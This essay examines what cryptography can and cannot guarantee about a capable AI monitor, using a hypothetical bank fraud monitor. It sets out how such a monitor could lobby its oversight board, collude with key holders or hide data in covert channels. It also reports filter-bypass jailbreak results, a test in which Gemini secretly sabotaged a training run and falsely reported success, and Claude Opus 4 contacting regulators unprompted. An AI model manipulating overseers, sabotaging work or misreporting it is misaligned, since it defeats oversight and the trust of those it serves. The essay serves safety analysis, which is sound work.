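# What cryptography can and cannot constrain in a capable AI monitor: persuasion, collusion and covert channels

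## AI monitors and the cryptography meant to keep them accountable

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines data about people or other computer systems and reports whatever its rules specify. Banks use them to look for fraud in payment records, and police forces use them to find wanted cars in photographs of licence plates. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting and authenticating data, can help hold a monitor to its rules. It can prove to people who never see the data that the monitor ran the approved program on the approved data and released only the approved output. It is an open question whether a capable monitor could get round these constraints without breaking them.

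A monitor's subjects are the people whose data it examines. Its principals are the people or bodies it reports to, and they can change what it may do. Key holders have the cryptographic keys, or shares of keys, needed to unlock the data or approve a change. Auditors check from outside that the arrangement runs as promised. The mandate is the rule that sets what data the monitor may examine, what it may look for and what it may report.

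Outsiders now mostly depend on what operators and investigative journalists choose to publish. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems can serve authoritarian ends, notes that investigations have revealed more about the technical workings of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a Chinese surveillance system, than is publicly known about the licence-plate readers of the American company Flock Safety. Where evidence exists, it makes a difference. When Amsterdam dismantled a screening system called SlimmeCheck, city officials could cite evaluation data showing that it did worse than the analogue procedure already in use.

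### Structured transparency

Structured transparency means arranging information flows so that approved uses are possible and other uses are not. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) introduced a vocabulary for the idea and credits the name to the engineer Eric Drexler. It says a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, about who should be able to know what, when they should know it and what they should be able to do with the knowledge. The definition doesn't specify what those standards should be. A secret ballot enforces standards under which the public learns the true count and nobody learns how a neighbour voted, but a system enforcing a police state's standards could also meet the definition.

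One of their examples is the bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. Garfinkel (2018) worked through the example in a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference. A police officer with no tools can either open the bag and see everything private inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing about a bomb. With a dog, the officer opens the bag only after a bark. If the dog never errs, the officer learns only what matters for security. The owner can see that a dog did the search and hear whether it barked, so the officer cannot easily lie about the result.

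Trask and colleagues divide the aim into five components, and the sniffer dog has a version of each. Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it, as when the officer has a bag searched without looking inside. Output privacy limits what the recipient can infer about the input from the result, and a bark reveals very little. Input verification establishes that the data came from the right source, which here means that the passenger carried this bag in and nobody swapped it. Output verification establishes that the data was processed as promised, and for a dog the evidence is a training record and a known error rate.

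Flow governance, the fifth component, concerns who can change the arrangement. It guarantees to everyone with a stake in the information that the flow will keep to its intended use. Passengers in a queue, for example, could not tell by looking whether the police had retrained an explosives dog to smell cash.

Without computers, these components conflict with one another. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it as they please, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. They also describe a bundling problem, in which a fact is often convincing only alongside other facts. For example, a bar won't accept a date of birth cut out of a driving licence, so a customer proving their age also reveals their name and address. The usual remedy is to appoint a trusted overseer who sees everything and vouches for the result. But the overseer then knows more than anyone else and could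 misuse that knowledge, which creates the recursive oversight problem, where each overseer needs another to watch them.

Cryptography can stop this regress at one point, the auditor's access to data. Suppose an auditor can search a company's encrypted accounts for patterns typical of fraud, with proof that the search ran correctly, and see only the answer. That auditor gains no store of secrets to abuse. Trask and colleagues conclude that small actors could audit information they cannot access themselves. This seems right about access, but people still need the authority to choose the tests and to amend the information flow when circumstances change. Those people need watching however little raw data they see.

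### The case for softening the trade-off

Garfinkel argues for such tools by describing two bad futures. In one, governments gather more and more data, analyse it more and more cheaply, and drift towards authoritarian control. In the other, a technology such as synthetic biology lets a small group harm enormous numbers of people, and nobody is watching closely enough to stop them. Debates about surveillance tend to assume that making one of these futures less likely makes the other more likely.

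He finds two trade-offs behind that assumption. Privacy seems to reduce security, because the officer who doesn't open the bag misses the bomb. Accountability also seems to reduce security, because an agency that publishes its search criteria shows criminals how to evade them. The steeper these trade-offs are, the more political resistance any remedy for either danger will meet, so even someone who worries about only one of the two futures has a reason to want both trade-offs reduced.

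Garfinkel's evidence is a handful of worked cases. To identify someone who robbed three banks, police have in the past collected the records of every cell tower near the robberies, covering tens of thousands of people, and searched them for a name that appears three times. A protocol published in 2014 reveals only the names that appear in all three sets, perhaps one or two. Another, from 2015, finds mismatches between one company's reported purchases and another's reported sales, a sign of tax fraud, without collecting either company's books. Garfinkel believed the Estonian government had used it. For accountability, he cites Joshua Kroll's 2016 work on proving that an agency still follows an approved procedure without revealing the procedure's details.

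On his account, automation also has simpler benefits. Like the dog, software can inspect raw data so that people don't have to. It keeps more reliable logs than people do, and its error rate is measurable, whereas hardly anyone knows how often a given officer's suspicions prove correct. Software is also less prone to some human abuses, such as looking up partners and exes, which analysts at the US National Security Agency apparently did often enough to have a word for it, LoveInt.

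Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* gives the AI much more freedom. It sketches a system for detecting plots such as hijackings or bioterrorism, in which AI systems work inside a security boundary with rich raw data and can follow any clue, but can report only specific threat identifiers. Human investigators can then make a limited number of queries about a particular case, and substantial evidence of a serious threat gives them broader access, much as a subpoena would. The limit on queries is meant to prevent mass surveillance, and permissions that require several keys stop any one official from acting alone. As precedents, Drexler cites banks, which already look for fraud and money laundering in anonymised transactions, and the United States and the Soviet Union, which accepted inspections of missile sites under limits on their frequency and scope.

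The two arguments depend on different kinds of system, though. The cell-tower search and the tax matching each compute a fixed function that a reader could check line by line, and that function determines what the system can output. Drexler's pattern-finder has discretion over which clues to follow and what to flag. He lists complexity, reliability and trust in the system's design and operation as the challenges ahead, but does not include the risk that a model might use its permitted reports to pursue an aim of its own.

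### A bank monitor and its tools

A hypothetical AI monitor screens the encrypted payment records of ten million bank accounts for fraud. Its developers committed to its model in advance, so that a later swap would be detectable. The monitor produces a weekly 500-word report and alerts that refer to accounts by case number. Any three of five trustees can together reveal the account holder's name. An oversight board reads the weekly report and can amend the monitor's mandate, for instance by adding a kind of record or an offence.

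Here, the account holders are the subjects, the board is the principal, the trustees are key holders, and an outside auditor checks the proofs and logs. Alerts and reports cross the output boundary, where a result leaves the protected computation and reaches a recipient.

The design closely resembles one proposed by Andrew Trask. *Recent Developments in Cryptography and Potential Long-Term Consequences* (Garfinkel, 2017) examines Trask's proposal, in which a government agency trains a classifier to predict an offence, an independent body checks it, and the agency encrypts the classifier's parameters. Companies run the encrypted classifier on their users' data and send back results that only the agency can decrypt. The agency gets a list of suspects without seeing the underlying data, and the companies see neither the list nor the parameters.

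One of Garfinkel's several caveats is that it may be impractical to build a classifier that is accurate enough for rare offences. This would apply even if the cryptography worked perfectly and added no overhead. Suppose one account in ten thousand is fraudulent. The bank monitor then has 1,000 culprits to find, and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would also flag about 10,000 innocent account holders. Even if the monitor caught every culprit, about ten in every eleven alerts sent to the trustees would be about an innocent person.

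The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to state their problem clearly before they choose any advanced cryptography, advice that Schneier (2025) singles out for praise in *NCSC Guidance on “Advanced Cryptography”*. The bank needs several tools because its problem has three parts. It must let only a program read ten million people's payments, show afterwards which program it was, and keep any single official from identifying a customer.

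A cryptographic commitment is a published value that fixes a program or a piece of data without revealing it. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. Anyone can check whether data match a code, a small change in the data produces a very different code, and finding two inputs with the same code is impractically hard. The monitor's developers publish a hash computed from the model's parameters and a secret random string, which stops outsiders from testing guesses about the parameters. If anyone swaps the model later, the hash will not match. WikiLeaks has posted hashes of documents before releasing them, and Garfinkel reports at least one case in which the released files did not match. A commitment guarantees that a switch is detectable, but auditors still have to test the model's quality.

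A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the bank example, H is the hash function, c₁ is the published commitment to the model, c₂ is the commitment to the payment records and y is the output. The statement is that there exist a model M, records D and random strings r and s such that H(M, r) = c₁, H(D, s) = c₂ and M(D) = y. The auditor checks the proof without seeing M or D. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) uses zk-SNARKs, which are compact zero-knowledge proofs that need no back-and-forth between the two sides, to support claims about a model's performance and fairness while keeping its weights secret. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes the practical need: people who receive a model's predictions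 want to know that they come from the version that passed the audit.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result from private inputs, with each learning only its own prescribed output. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) explains the standard definition of security, which compares a protocol with an imaginary setting where an incorruptible outsider collects everyone's inputs, does the calculation and hands back the answers. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in the real exchange of messages than in the imaginary setting. If a majority of the parties are honest, protocols can also guarantee that the honest parties get their answer. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to halt the process. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used the method to compute pay statistics for 166,705 employees of 114 companies. Several banks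 could use it to follow a chain of payments that runs through all of them without showing one another their records. A dishonest bank could still enter false records, and guarding against this requires signed inputs and extra computation.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. Fully homomorphic schemes, which date from 2009, can do this for any computation. They protect the inputs and all intermediate values, but the protection ends once somebody decrypts the output, according to *Homomorphic encryption (HE)* from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. They also require heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Multi-party computation requires less computation but more communication between machines.

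Threshold decryption splits a key among several holders so that a fixed number of them must act before anyone can read the data. It builds on Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is a number k and the constant term of a random curve q(x) = k + ax + bx², computed modulo a large prime. With five trustees, the first receives q(1), the second q(2), and so on up to q(5). Three points determine the curve, so any three trustees can work out q(0), which is k. Two trustees who pool their shares learn nothing about the key, because for every possible value of k there is exactly one curve through their two points, and all these curves are equally likely. In a full threshold scheme, each trustee applies a share to the encrypted name and the trustees combine only the partial results, so nobody reassembles the key. The scheme guarantees that three trustees took part, but not that they decided independently.

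Differential privacy deals with what results give away. As Lindell points out, two people who compute their average salary by a perfectly secure protocol can each work out the other's pay from the answer. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that one person's data can change the probability of any result only by a bounded factor. Formally, a randomised procedure A satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's records and any set S of possible results,

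Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S],

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11. To publish the number of customers who sent money abroad this week, the bank would add noise of typical size 1/ε, here about ten customers, which hardly matters in a total of many thousands. Alerts cannot have protection of this strength and still be much use, since an alert is supposed to depend on one account's data.

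An append-only log records each alert, unmasking and amendment to the mandate. The system groups these records into blocks, and the header of each block contains a hash of the block's records and a hash of the previous header. Editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on, so an auditor who has kept a single recent header hash can detect any change to the records before it. The log contains no trace of an event that nobody entered.

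Some of these tools are not ready for use on ten million accounts. Hashes and digital signatures are everyday technology, but NIST (2026), the American standards institute, issued its first call for multi-party threshold schemes only in January 2026, to gather reference material. In 2023, Bluemke and colleagues still found a lack of general-purpose software for computing on hidden inputs. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, a later survey by Garfinkel, calls it premature to predict that any of the newer techniques will transform society as earlier technologies did. The bank example nevertheless assumes that every tool works at an acceptable price, so faster cryptography will not solve any problems that a capable monitor could still cause in that example.

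Much oversight assumes that the system being overseen has no stake in how people act on its output. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure works while the governed system is passive, but stops working once the system responds strategically or controls both the disclosure and its interpretation. The paper cites a finding that frontier AI models detect safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs accordingly.

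Trask and colleagues described how a malevolent human actor could analyse people's online activity in fully encrypted form, add differential privacy, and still use the insights to manipulate them. A capable AI monitor could likewise misuse its position in three ways without breaking any of the bank's cryptography. It could use influence, the effect of its outputs on what readers believe or decide, to get the oversight board to widen the monitor's mandate. It could collude with three of the trustees, or with the auditor, to defeat a check that depends on their independence. It could also use a covert channel, hiding information about account holders in the wording of the weekly report or the order of the alerts, where the board would see nothing unusual.

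## What a cryptographic guarantee says and where it stops

The bank's cryptography guarantees secrecy and correct execution. Cryptographers define both precisely, and the monitor's output can be accurate, authorised and manipulative without violating either definition.

### The guarantees, stated exactly

Suppose several banks hold private inputs x₁, …, xₙ and want to compute y = f(x₁, …, xₙ) for some fixed function f. A protocol might leak secrets through its intermediate messages, so the definition of security covers everything that a party sees during the run: its own input, its own random choices and every message it receives. Call this viewᵢ for party i. The protocol keeps the other inputs secret from party i if there is an efficient program S, called a simulator, for which

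S(xᵢ, y) ≈ viewᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ),

where ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart. The simulator gets only what party i would have had in the imaginary setting with an incorruptible outsider, which cryptographers call the ideal setting. If S can forge a convincing transcript from so little, the real transcript contained nothing else of use. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (2026) puts the same idea in terms of belief: each party's beliefs about the others' secrets should change exactly as they would in the ideal setting. This version assumes that everyone follows the protocol. For parties who cheat, the definition also compares the results that the honest parties receive.

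The definition places no conditions on f. Under it, banks could securely compute a function that prints every customer's payments in full, because the outsider in the ideal setting would print them too. The simulator receives all of y, so anything y reveals, and any effect it has on a reader, also occurs in the ideal setting.

The zero-knowledge proof assures the auditor of correct execution, meaning that y = M(D) for the committed model M and payment records D. It assumes that nobody can find two models with the same hash, and a cheating operator has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement. If the model picks its words partly at random, the operator also needs to commit to the random seed. Otherwise it could run the model many times and publish the report it preferred.

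Now suppose that training has made M manipulative. It tends to write whichever report is most likely to persuade the oversight board to add new kinds of record to those it examines, and its developers committed to the model without noticing this tendency. Each week M produces an accurate report whose examples all involve records it cannot yet examine. The proof verifies because the report is the committed model's output on the committed data. Nobody learns anything about the accounts beyond what y contains.

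### Why influence falls outside them

The general argument has three premises.

1. Guarantees of secrecy and correct execution are statements about computations: which program ran, on what inputs, and what anyone could learn from the messages.
2. Influence is the effect of the output y on what its recipient believes or decides.
3. The recipient's judgment is not one of the computations in the protocol.

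These guarantees therefore do not limit how much the report y can influence the board's decision, B(y). A credulous board and a sceptical one can read the same report and decide differently, even though the proof that y = M(D) is equally valid for both.

This doesn't show that a monitor's influence would be large or bad. An alert that leads three trustees to unmask a real fraudster is also influence, and it is the reason for having a monitor, so the bank can't aim to eliminate influence altogether.

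A differential privacy guarantee about a report also covers any decision people make from it. If one customer's data can change the probability of any report by at most a factor of e^ε, it can change the probability of any board decision based on the report by at most the same factor, however easily the board is persuaded. But the guarantee limits only the effect of one customer's records. To limit the monitor's effect in the same way, the bank would need reports that were almost equally likely whichever model wrote them, and the monitor would then serve no purpose.

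A more modest version would keep the monitor's reports statistically close to those of a simpler model that people already trust. This would limit how much more likely a bad decision could be with the monitor than with the simpler model. That seems worth having, although people would still have to judge the simpler model's influence by other means.

### Automating the reader

Premise 3 describes a design choice, so the bank could choose differently. It could replace the board with a published rule, such as giving the monitor access to card records once card fraud losses pass £10 million in a quarter. The operator could then prove the whole chain, from payment records to decision, as a single computation. The argument would no longer apply to that decision, because there would be no board to persuade.

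This is a good answer for routine decisions but a weaker one for changes to the mandate. If the rule depends on the monitor's own estimate of losses, the monitor can reach the threshold by estimating high. People also have to write the rule and revise it when it works badly, and what they read beforehand can influence them, so the output boundary has moved from the board to them.

Many decisions are too complicated for a rule of this kind, but another AI model could read the reports instead. The paper presented in Schneier on Security's *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025) argues that capable models can act as the trusted third party in private computations that were previously infeasible. Such a model could read a 500-word report, and the operator could in principle prove which model read it and what it decided. But that proof would be just as valid if the report had persuaded the model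 to make a bad decision.

### Proving that a report is not manipulative

A zero-knowledge proof can cover any statement that an efficient program can check. South defines verifiability as the ability to confirm that specific properties of an AI system, or claims about it, hold, so someone has to specify the property or claim first.

Some useful properties of a weekly report are easy to specify. The number of alerts in the text should match the number in the log, and every case the report cites should exist. But a manipulative report could pass both checks, because manipulation depends on how the report affects the board compared with how another accurate report would have affected it. There is no agreed formula for that comparison.

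To approximate a guarantee about how a board responds to a monitor's report, developers might train a simulated board, commit to it cryptographically, and prove that it makes the same decision after reading the report as after reading a plain table of figures. The guarantee would cover the simulated board. Its value for the real board would depend on how closely the two resembled each other, and a monitor that had learned where they differed could write reports that exploit the differences.

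### Filtering the output

A filter is a program that sits between the monitor and the board and withholds any report that looks manipulative. It doesn't need proof that a report is harmless. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves limits on what filters can do. The paper is mainly concerned with people using chatbots to get dangerous content.

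The proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take at least a set amount of computation to solve. If they do, then for every model M and every prompt x, there exist a measure of harm and another model M′, about as fast as M, such that M′ responds to every harmful prompt with outputs that are harmful on that measure, but no efficient output filter can distinguish them from M's answers to x. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

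The measure of harm represents long-run consequences. Neither the model nor the filter has access to it, and evaluating it may take far longer than running either. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The board may likewise discover that a report was manipulative only months later, when the mandate has already grown.

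The impossibility result for filters that screen prompts applies only to filters that run significantly faster than the model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. Allowing the filter to rewrite prompts doesn't necessarily help. If a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, can survive a certain class of edits, then some harmful prompts can also survive a filter limited to those edits.

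Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get forbidden answers out of a model. Llama Guard, a filter with 8 billion parameters, let 34% of them through, and the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma let through 79%. The same filters passed between 59% and 90% of the answers that models then gave, depending on the pairing of filter and model. When the researchers disguised the prompts with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and told the model to decode them first, Llama Guard let 88% through. The experiments show how an attacker can exploit a filter that uses less computation than the model behind it, but the filters were small and the experiments don't measure how well a bank could detect lobbying.

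The bank still has several options under these theorems. They are worst-case results, which show that for some model and some measure of harm, every efficient filter fails. The bank's own monitor may not be such a model. Where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build, so the bank can block reports that print customers' names in plain text. The result about prompts does not rule out filters roughly as powerful as the model. All the results concern filters that work from outside the model, which is why Ball and colleagues conclude that an auditing body should have access to the model's internals, such as its weights.

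For the bank, this suggests that independent inspectors should examine the model's weights before the developers publish the commitment. The weekly proofs would then show that every later report came from the inspected model. The theorems do not settle whether such an inspection could rule out a tendency to lobby.

### Christiano's box

An early proposal combined encryption and filtering to contain a program far more dangerous than a bank monitor. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano (2010) asked how people could safely run an AI that they assumed was hostile and much more intelligent than they were. Encryption normally protects data from whoever runs the computer, but he proposed using it to protect the world from the program.

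He calls the program Hal. Its keepers encrypt Hal's code and data with fully homomorphic encryption and run everything in encrypted form, on a machine well away from the private key, so Hal's output is encrypted too. After a set time, the keepers destroy Hal and run an arbiter, a simple test program, on the encrypted output. They decrypt one bit of the result to learn whether the output passed.

In Christiano's scenario, Hal must hand over the code of a "certifiably friendly" AI, meaning one whose good behaviour a program can verify automatically. If the code fails the test, the keepers decrypt nothing more. If it passes, they run the new AI, still encrypted, and decrypt only the message it produces.

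The containment covers even physical channels that the keepers have never thought of. If running Hal had some detectable effect on the outside world, for instance through heat or radio emissions from the processor, an observer could use it to distinguish an encrypted run of Hal from an encrypted run of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. Operations that use the private key are an exception because they could leak the key, and Christiano suggests further precautions for them.

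He thought the weak point was the friendliness test, not the quarantine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, criticized the test in the comments. The box would be useful only if people could build a hostile superintelligence and could prove that a mind is friendly even when a hostile superintelligence designed it, but could not build a friendly AI themselves. Yudkowsky thought this combination was very unlikely. The proof techniques he had in mind were meant to preserve trusted programmers' good intentions while an AI repeatedly modified itself. Checking a finished mind from a hostile source would need much stronger techniques.

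Christiano replied that people were very unlikely to learn to build a friendly AI before they could build a hostile one. He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated the benefit of having a superintelligence write the proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In his view, the keepers need a formal language that can describe friendliness and in which a superhuman intelligence could find the proof. He conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem.

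Christiano's reply seems right for problems that somebody has formalised, and Yudkowsky's doubt seems right about friendliness, which nobody had formalised. Influence on an oversight board is much closer to friendliness in this respect. According to the discussion under the post, the arbiter can reject good outputs but must never accept a bad one, because a superhuman intelligence would be searching for exactly the case that the arbiter gets wrong.

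Christiano noted that even with a perfect arbiter, Hal could influence its keepers by choosing which answer they see whenever several would pass the test. If a question has a single verifiable answer, Hal can only give it or withhold it. The bank's weekly report is an extreme case. If it has 25 sentences with two acceptable versions each, 2²⁵ different reports (more than 33 million) would pass the same filter, and the monitor could submit the one it expected to influence the board most effectively.

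Christiano tried to remove this choice in a follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010). He observed that even a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain an encoded threat or trick. He therefore proposed that the filter report only whether the AI found a proof, and always after exactly ten minutes, so that the timing carries no message.

The keepers then recover the proof by asking yes-or-no questions, each to a fresh AI. They ask whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the answer is yes. Then they ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continue digit by digit. They end up with the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, which no AI chose. A faster variant would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

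An AI cannot fake a "yes", because the filter checks the proof, but it can withhold a proof it has found. Christiano relied on rewards and punishments to prevent this. Commenters objected that the AIs could predict one another's behaviour and cooperate, each withholding the innocent proofs and accepting its punishment until the questions led to a longer proof with a harmful message inside. Christiano at first defended the scheme, but later added a note that it "doesn't work at all". The encryption and the one-bit filter had not failed, but the scheme also depended on an assumption about what the AIs would want, which no cryptographic proof covered.

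### What the guarantees cost

In 2010 Christiano called homomorphic encryption very inefficient and expected it to improve. Sixteen years later, *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* still describes it as extremely slow. Estimates of the slowdown for general computation range from a thousandfold to a millionfold. At those rates, an hour of the bank monitor's work would take between six weeks and 114 years.

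The 2026 post recommends multi-party computation for the box instead. The keepers give secret shares of the program to at least three separate computers, and no single share reveals anything, even to someone with unlimited computing power. In a demonstration on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules, each step took about a second, roughly three times as long as without the protocol.

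That figure is for a toy program with all three sets of shares on one machine. The post recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, because researchers have confirmed leaks between isolated machines up to 87.5 metres apart. Distance adds delay, since the computers must exchange messages for each layer of multiplications. The post estimates that a message between opposite sides of the Earth takes 0.05 seconds, so 10,000 such layers would add more than eight minutes. At one kilometre, they would add about 0.03 seconds. The arrangement also depends on the three parties not pooling their shares.

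An auditor can check a compact zero-knowledge proof quickly, but the operator needs far more computation to produce it than to run the model, because the proof has to account for every step of the model's run. According to the 2025 paper featured on Schneier on Security, cryptographic approaches, including zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation, were still limited in the size and complexity of the applications they could handle.

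An operator that lacks the resources to prove every report could publish commitments to all of them and then let the auditor pick one in ten at random for a full proof. An operator that cheated every week for a year would have a 0.9⁵², or about 0.4%, chance of going undetected. One that cheated only once would have a 90% chance.

South also runs large language models confidentially in trusted execution environments. These environments are protected areas of a processor that hide code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to which program is running. Running a model this way is much faster than computing on encrypted data, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

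## Why a monitor might seek a wider mandate

Cryptography does not stop the bank's monitor from influencing the oversight board, but a monitor also needs a reason to seek more access from the board. Lobbying is influence aimed at changing the monitor's own mandate, access or resources. The bank's monitor would be lobbying if it wrote its weekly reports so as to get permission to read customers' messages as well as their payments.

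### Three routes to lobbying

A monitor could come to lobby by planning, through selection in training, or out of sincere concern.

A monitor that plans has a goal that wider access would help it reach, such as a high count of detected frauds. It infers that the board decides what it can read, predicts how the board would respond to different reports, and writes the report most likely to get it access to the messages.

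Training can favor reports that win the monitor a wider mandate even if the monitor never plans to seek one. Suppose the developers train the monitor on years of simulated reports and reward it for each fraud it catches. By chance, some versions often mention investigations that stalled for lack of messages. Boards that read these reports widen the mandate more often, those versions then catch more fraud, and training reinforces the way they write. The finished monitor might be good at persuading the board to widen its mandate without representing the board's reasoning at all.

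A monitor that sincerely cares about fraud victims may conclude, perhaps correctly, that reading messages would prevent losses. It would then favour a wider mandate even if its training had never rewarded one. If it argues for this openly and the board can weigh the argument, the monitor is arguably doing its job well. It becomes a problem when the monitor chooses which facts to report by how they will affect the board's decision.

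All three monitors could write identical reports, so the board couldn't tell them apart by reading. The difference matters for prevention because changing how developers score the monitor could stop selection and might stop planning, but a monitor that sincerely wanted to protect fraud victims would still want the messages.

### Defining an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define incentives without reference to what goes on inside a system. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the bank's diagram, the decision D is the report, the variable X is the mandate in later periods, and the utility U is the total number of frauds caught. The monitor has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is a decision d such that

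E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where U(X_d) is the score if X took the value that d would have given it and everything else followed from the monitor's actual decision. To apply this to the bank, imagine that the board set the mandate as if it had read a different report, while nothing else changed. If the expected number of catches would change, the monitor has an incentive to control the mandate through its reports.

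Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a directed path from D through X to U. The bank's diagram has such a path, because the report affects the mandate, the mandate determines the data, and the data affects how many frauds the monitor catches. But the path shows only that an incentive is possible, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

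Influence also has to be measured against a baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare an AI system's policy with a policy of inaction. The system influences a person if their "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, evolves with different probabilities than it would under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. For the bank's monitor, inaction could mean sending no report or sending a plain table of figures. Almost any useful report influences the board compared with sending none, so the plain table is a better baseline for detecting lobbying.

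A system may have an incentive and still never learn to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates three conditions. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its users want to read. A monitor that gains access to messages changes its inputs more drastically than the recommender does.

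### What wider access is worth

Suppose there are 100 frauds in each period, and the monitor catches 60 with payment data alone and 80 if it can also read customers' messages. A report that raises its chance of having access to the messages by 10 percentage points in each of the next nine periods adds an expected 0.1 × 20 × 9 = 18 catches to a score summed over all periods, but none to a score that ends with the current period.

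If writing the persuasive report meant catching five fewer frauds now, a monitor maximising total catches would still have reason to write it, because it would expect to catch 13 more frauds overall. Each later period brings an expected gain of two catches, so three periods would cover the loss.

Carroll and colleagues describe the same pattern in a recommender that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 under Bob's original preferences, but each later step scores +100 under his altered ones, so influencing him increases the total reward once the horizon exceeds two steps. They also prove a general result for a simplified setting with two possible reward functions and a predictable, irreversible switch between them. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy causes the switch once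 the horizon is long enough. The theorem does not cover the bank directly, because the board's decision depends partly on chance, but the reasoning is similar.

Many objectives give later rewards less weight. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, the weighted total of the 18 catches falls to about 11, and at 50% it falls to two.

Under a one-period score, the report is worth zero only if the board can't widen the mandate before the period ends. If a period lasts thirteen weeks and the board can widen the mandate after four, the report is worth 0.1 × 20 × 9/13, or about 1.4 catches, in that period. A short horizon can even encourage some kinds of influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because clickbait erodes users' trust.

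### Testing the premises

Planning can lead the bank's monitor to lobby only if it optimises over many periods, models its principals, and has a score that wider access would improve.

A learner may come to optimize for long-term results even when its developers intended it to consider only the short term. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple task in which a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable in future, so a less accurate guess now allows more accurate ones later. Ordinary training didn't lead learners to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. This could produce high rates of guesses above 0.5, even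 though performance was measured in the same way. In a simulated recommender, population-based training also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

A bank could create a similar loop by accident if it scored its monitors one period at a time but each year kept whichever version caught the most fraud. If different versions reported to different boards, those whose reports had persuaded their boards to grant access to messages would catch about 20 more cases of fraud a period. Selection among a few versions over a few years would be weak and noisy, but it could be much stronger in a simulator that ran the process thousands of times.

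The second premise, that the monitor models its principals, has some support from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put AI models to work in fictional organisations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, assigned to run a training experiment that it had objected to, reasoned that cancelling the job would alert its colleagues, who would restart it. It secretly replaced the approved data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs, while the eleven other models did so in one of their 220 runs combined. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also said that it might be in a test, so its behaviour in real use could differ. Selection doesn't depend on this premise, because it only requires that reports vary in how well they persuade the board.

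Whether wider access improves the monitor's score depends on what the bank measures. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has value of information if observing it before a decision raises the best achievable score. Customers' messages have this value only if they reveal something about fraud that the payment records don't and the score rewards the monitor for finding it. If the score were the share of frauds caught among those detectable from payments alone, the monitor would have no reason to seek messages. An ideal monitor could ignore useless messages, so extra access would never lower its score, but a real one might raise more false alarms.

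A monitor can lobby for wider access out of sincere concern, even if none of these facts about the score hold. It only has to believe that the access would prevent harm and be willing to act on that belief beyond its assigned role.

### Models that act for an apparent good

There is good evidence that AI models sometimes go beyond their role in this way. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude Opus 4 model describes a test simulation in which the model worked as an information assistant at a drug company and found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector general, copying the financial regulator and a news outlet.

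The model's instructions had told it to "act boldly in service of your values", even if this conflicted with routine procedures. Anthropic saw similar but less extreme behaviour with subtler instructions. In 414 test conversations, a classifier found 58 cases in which Claude Opus 4 took surprising high-impact actions without direct prompting, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. Not all of these actions were reports to outsiders.

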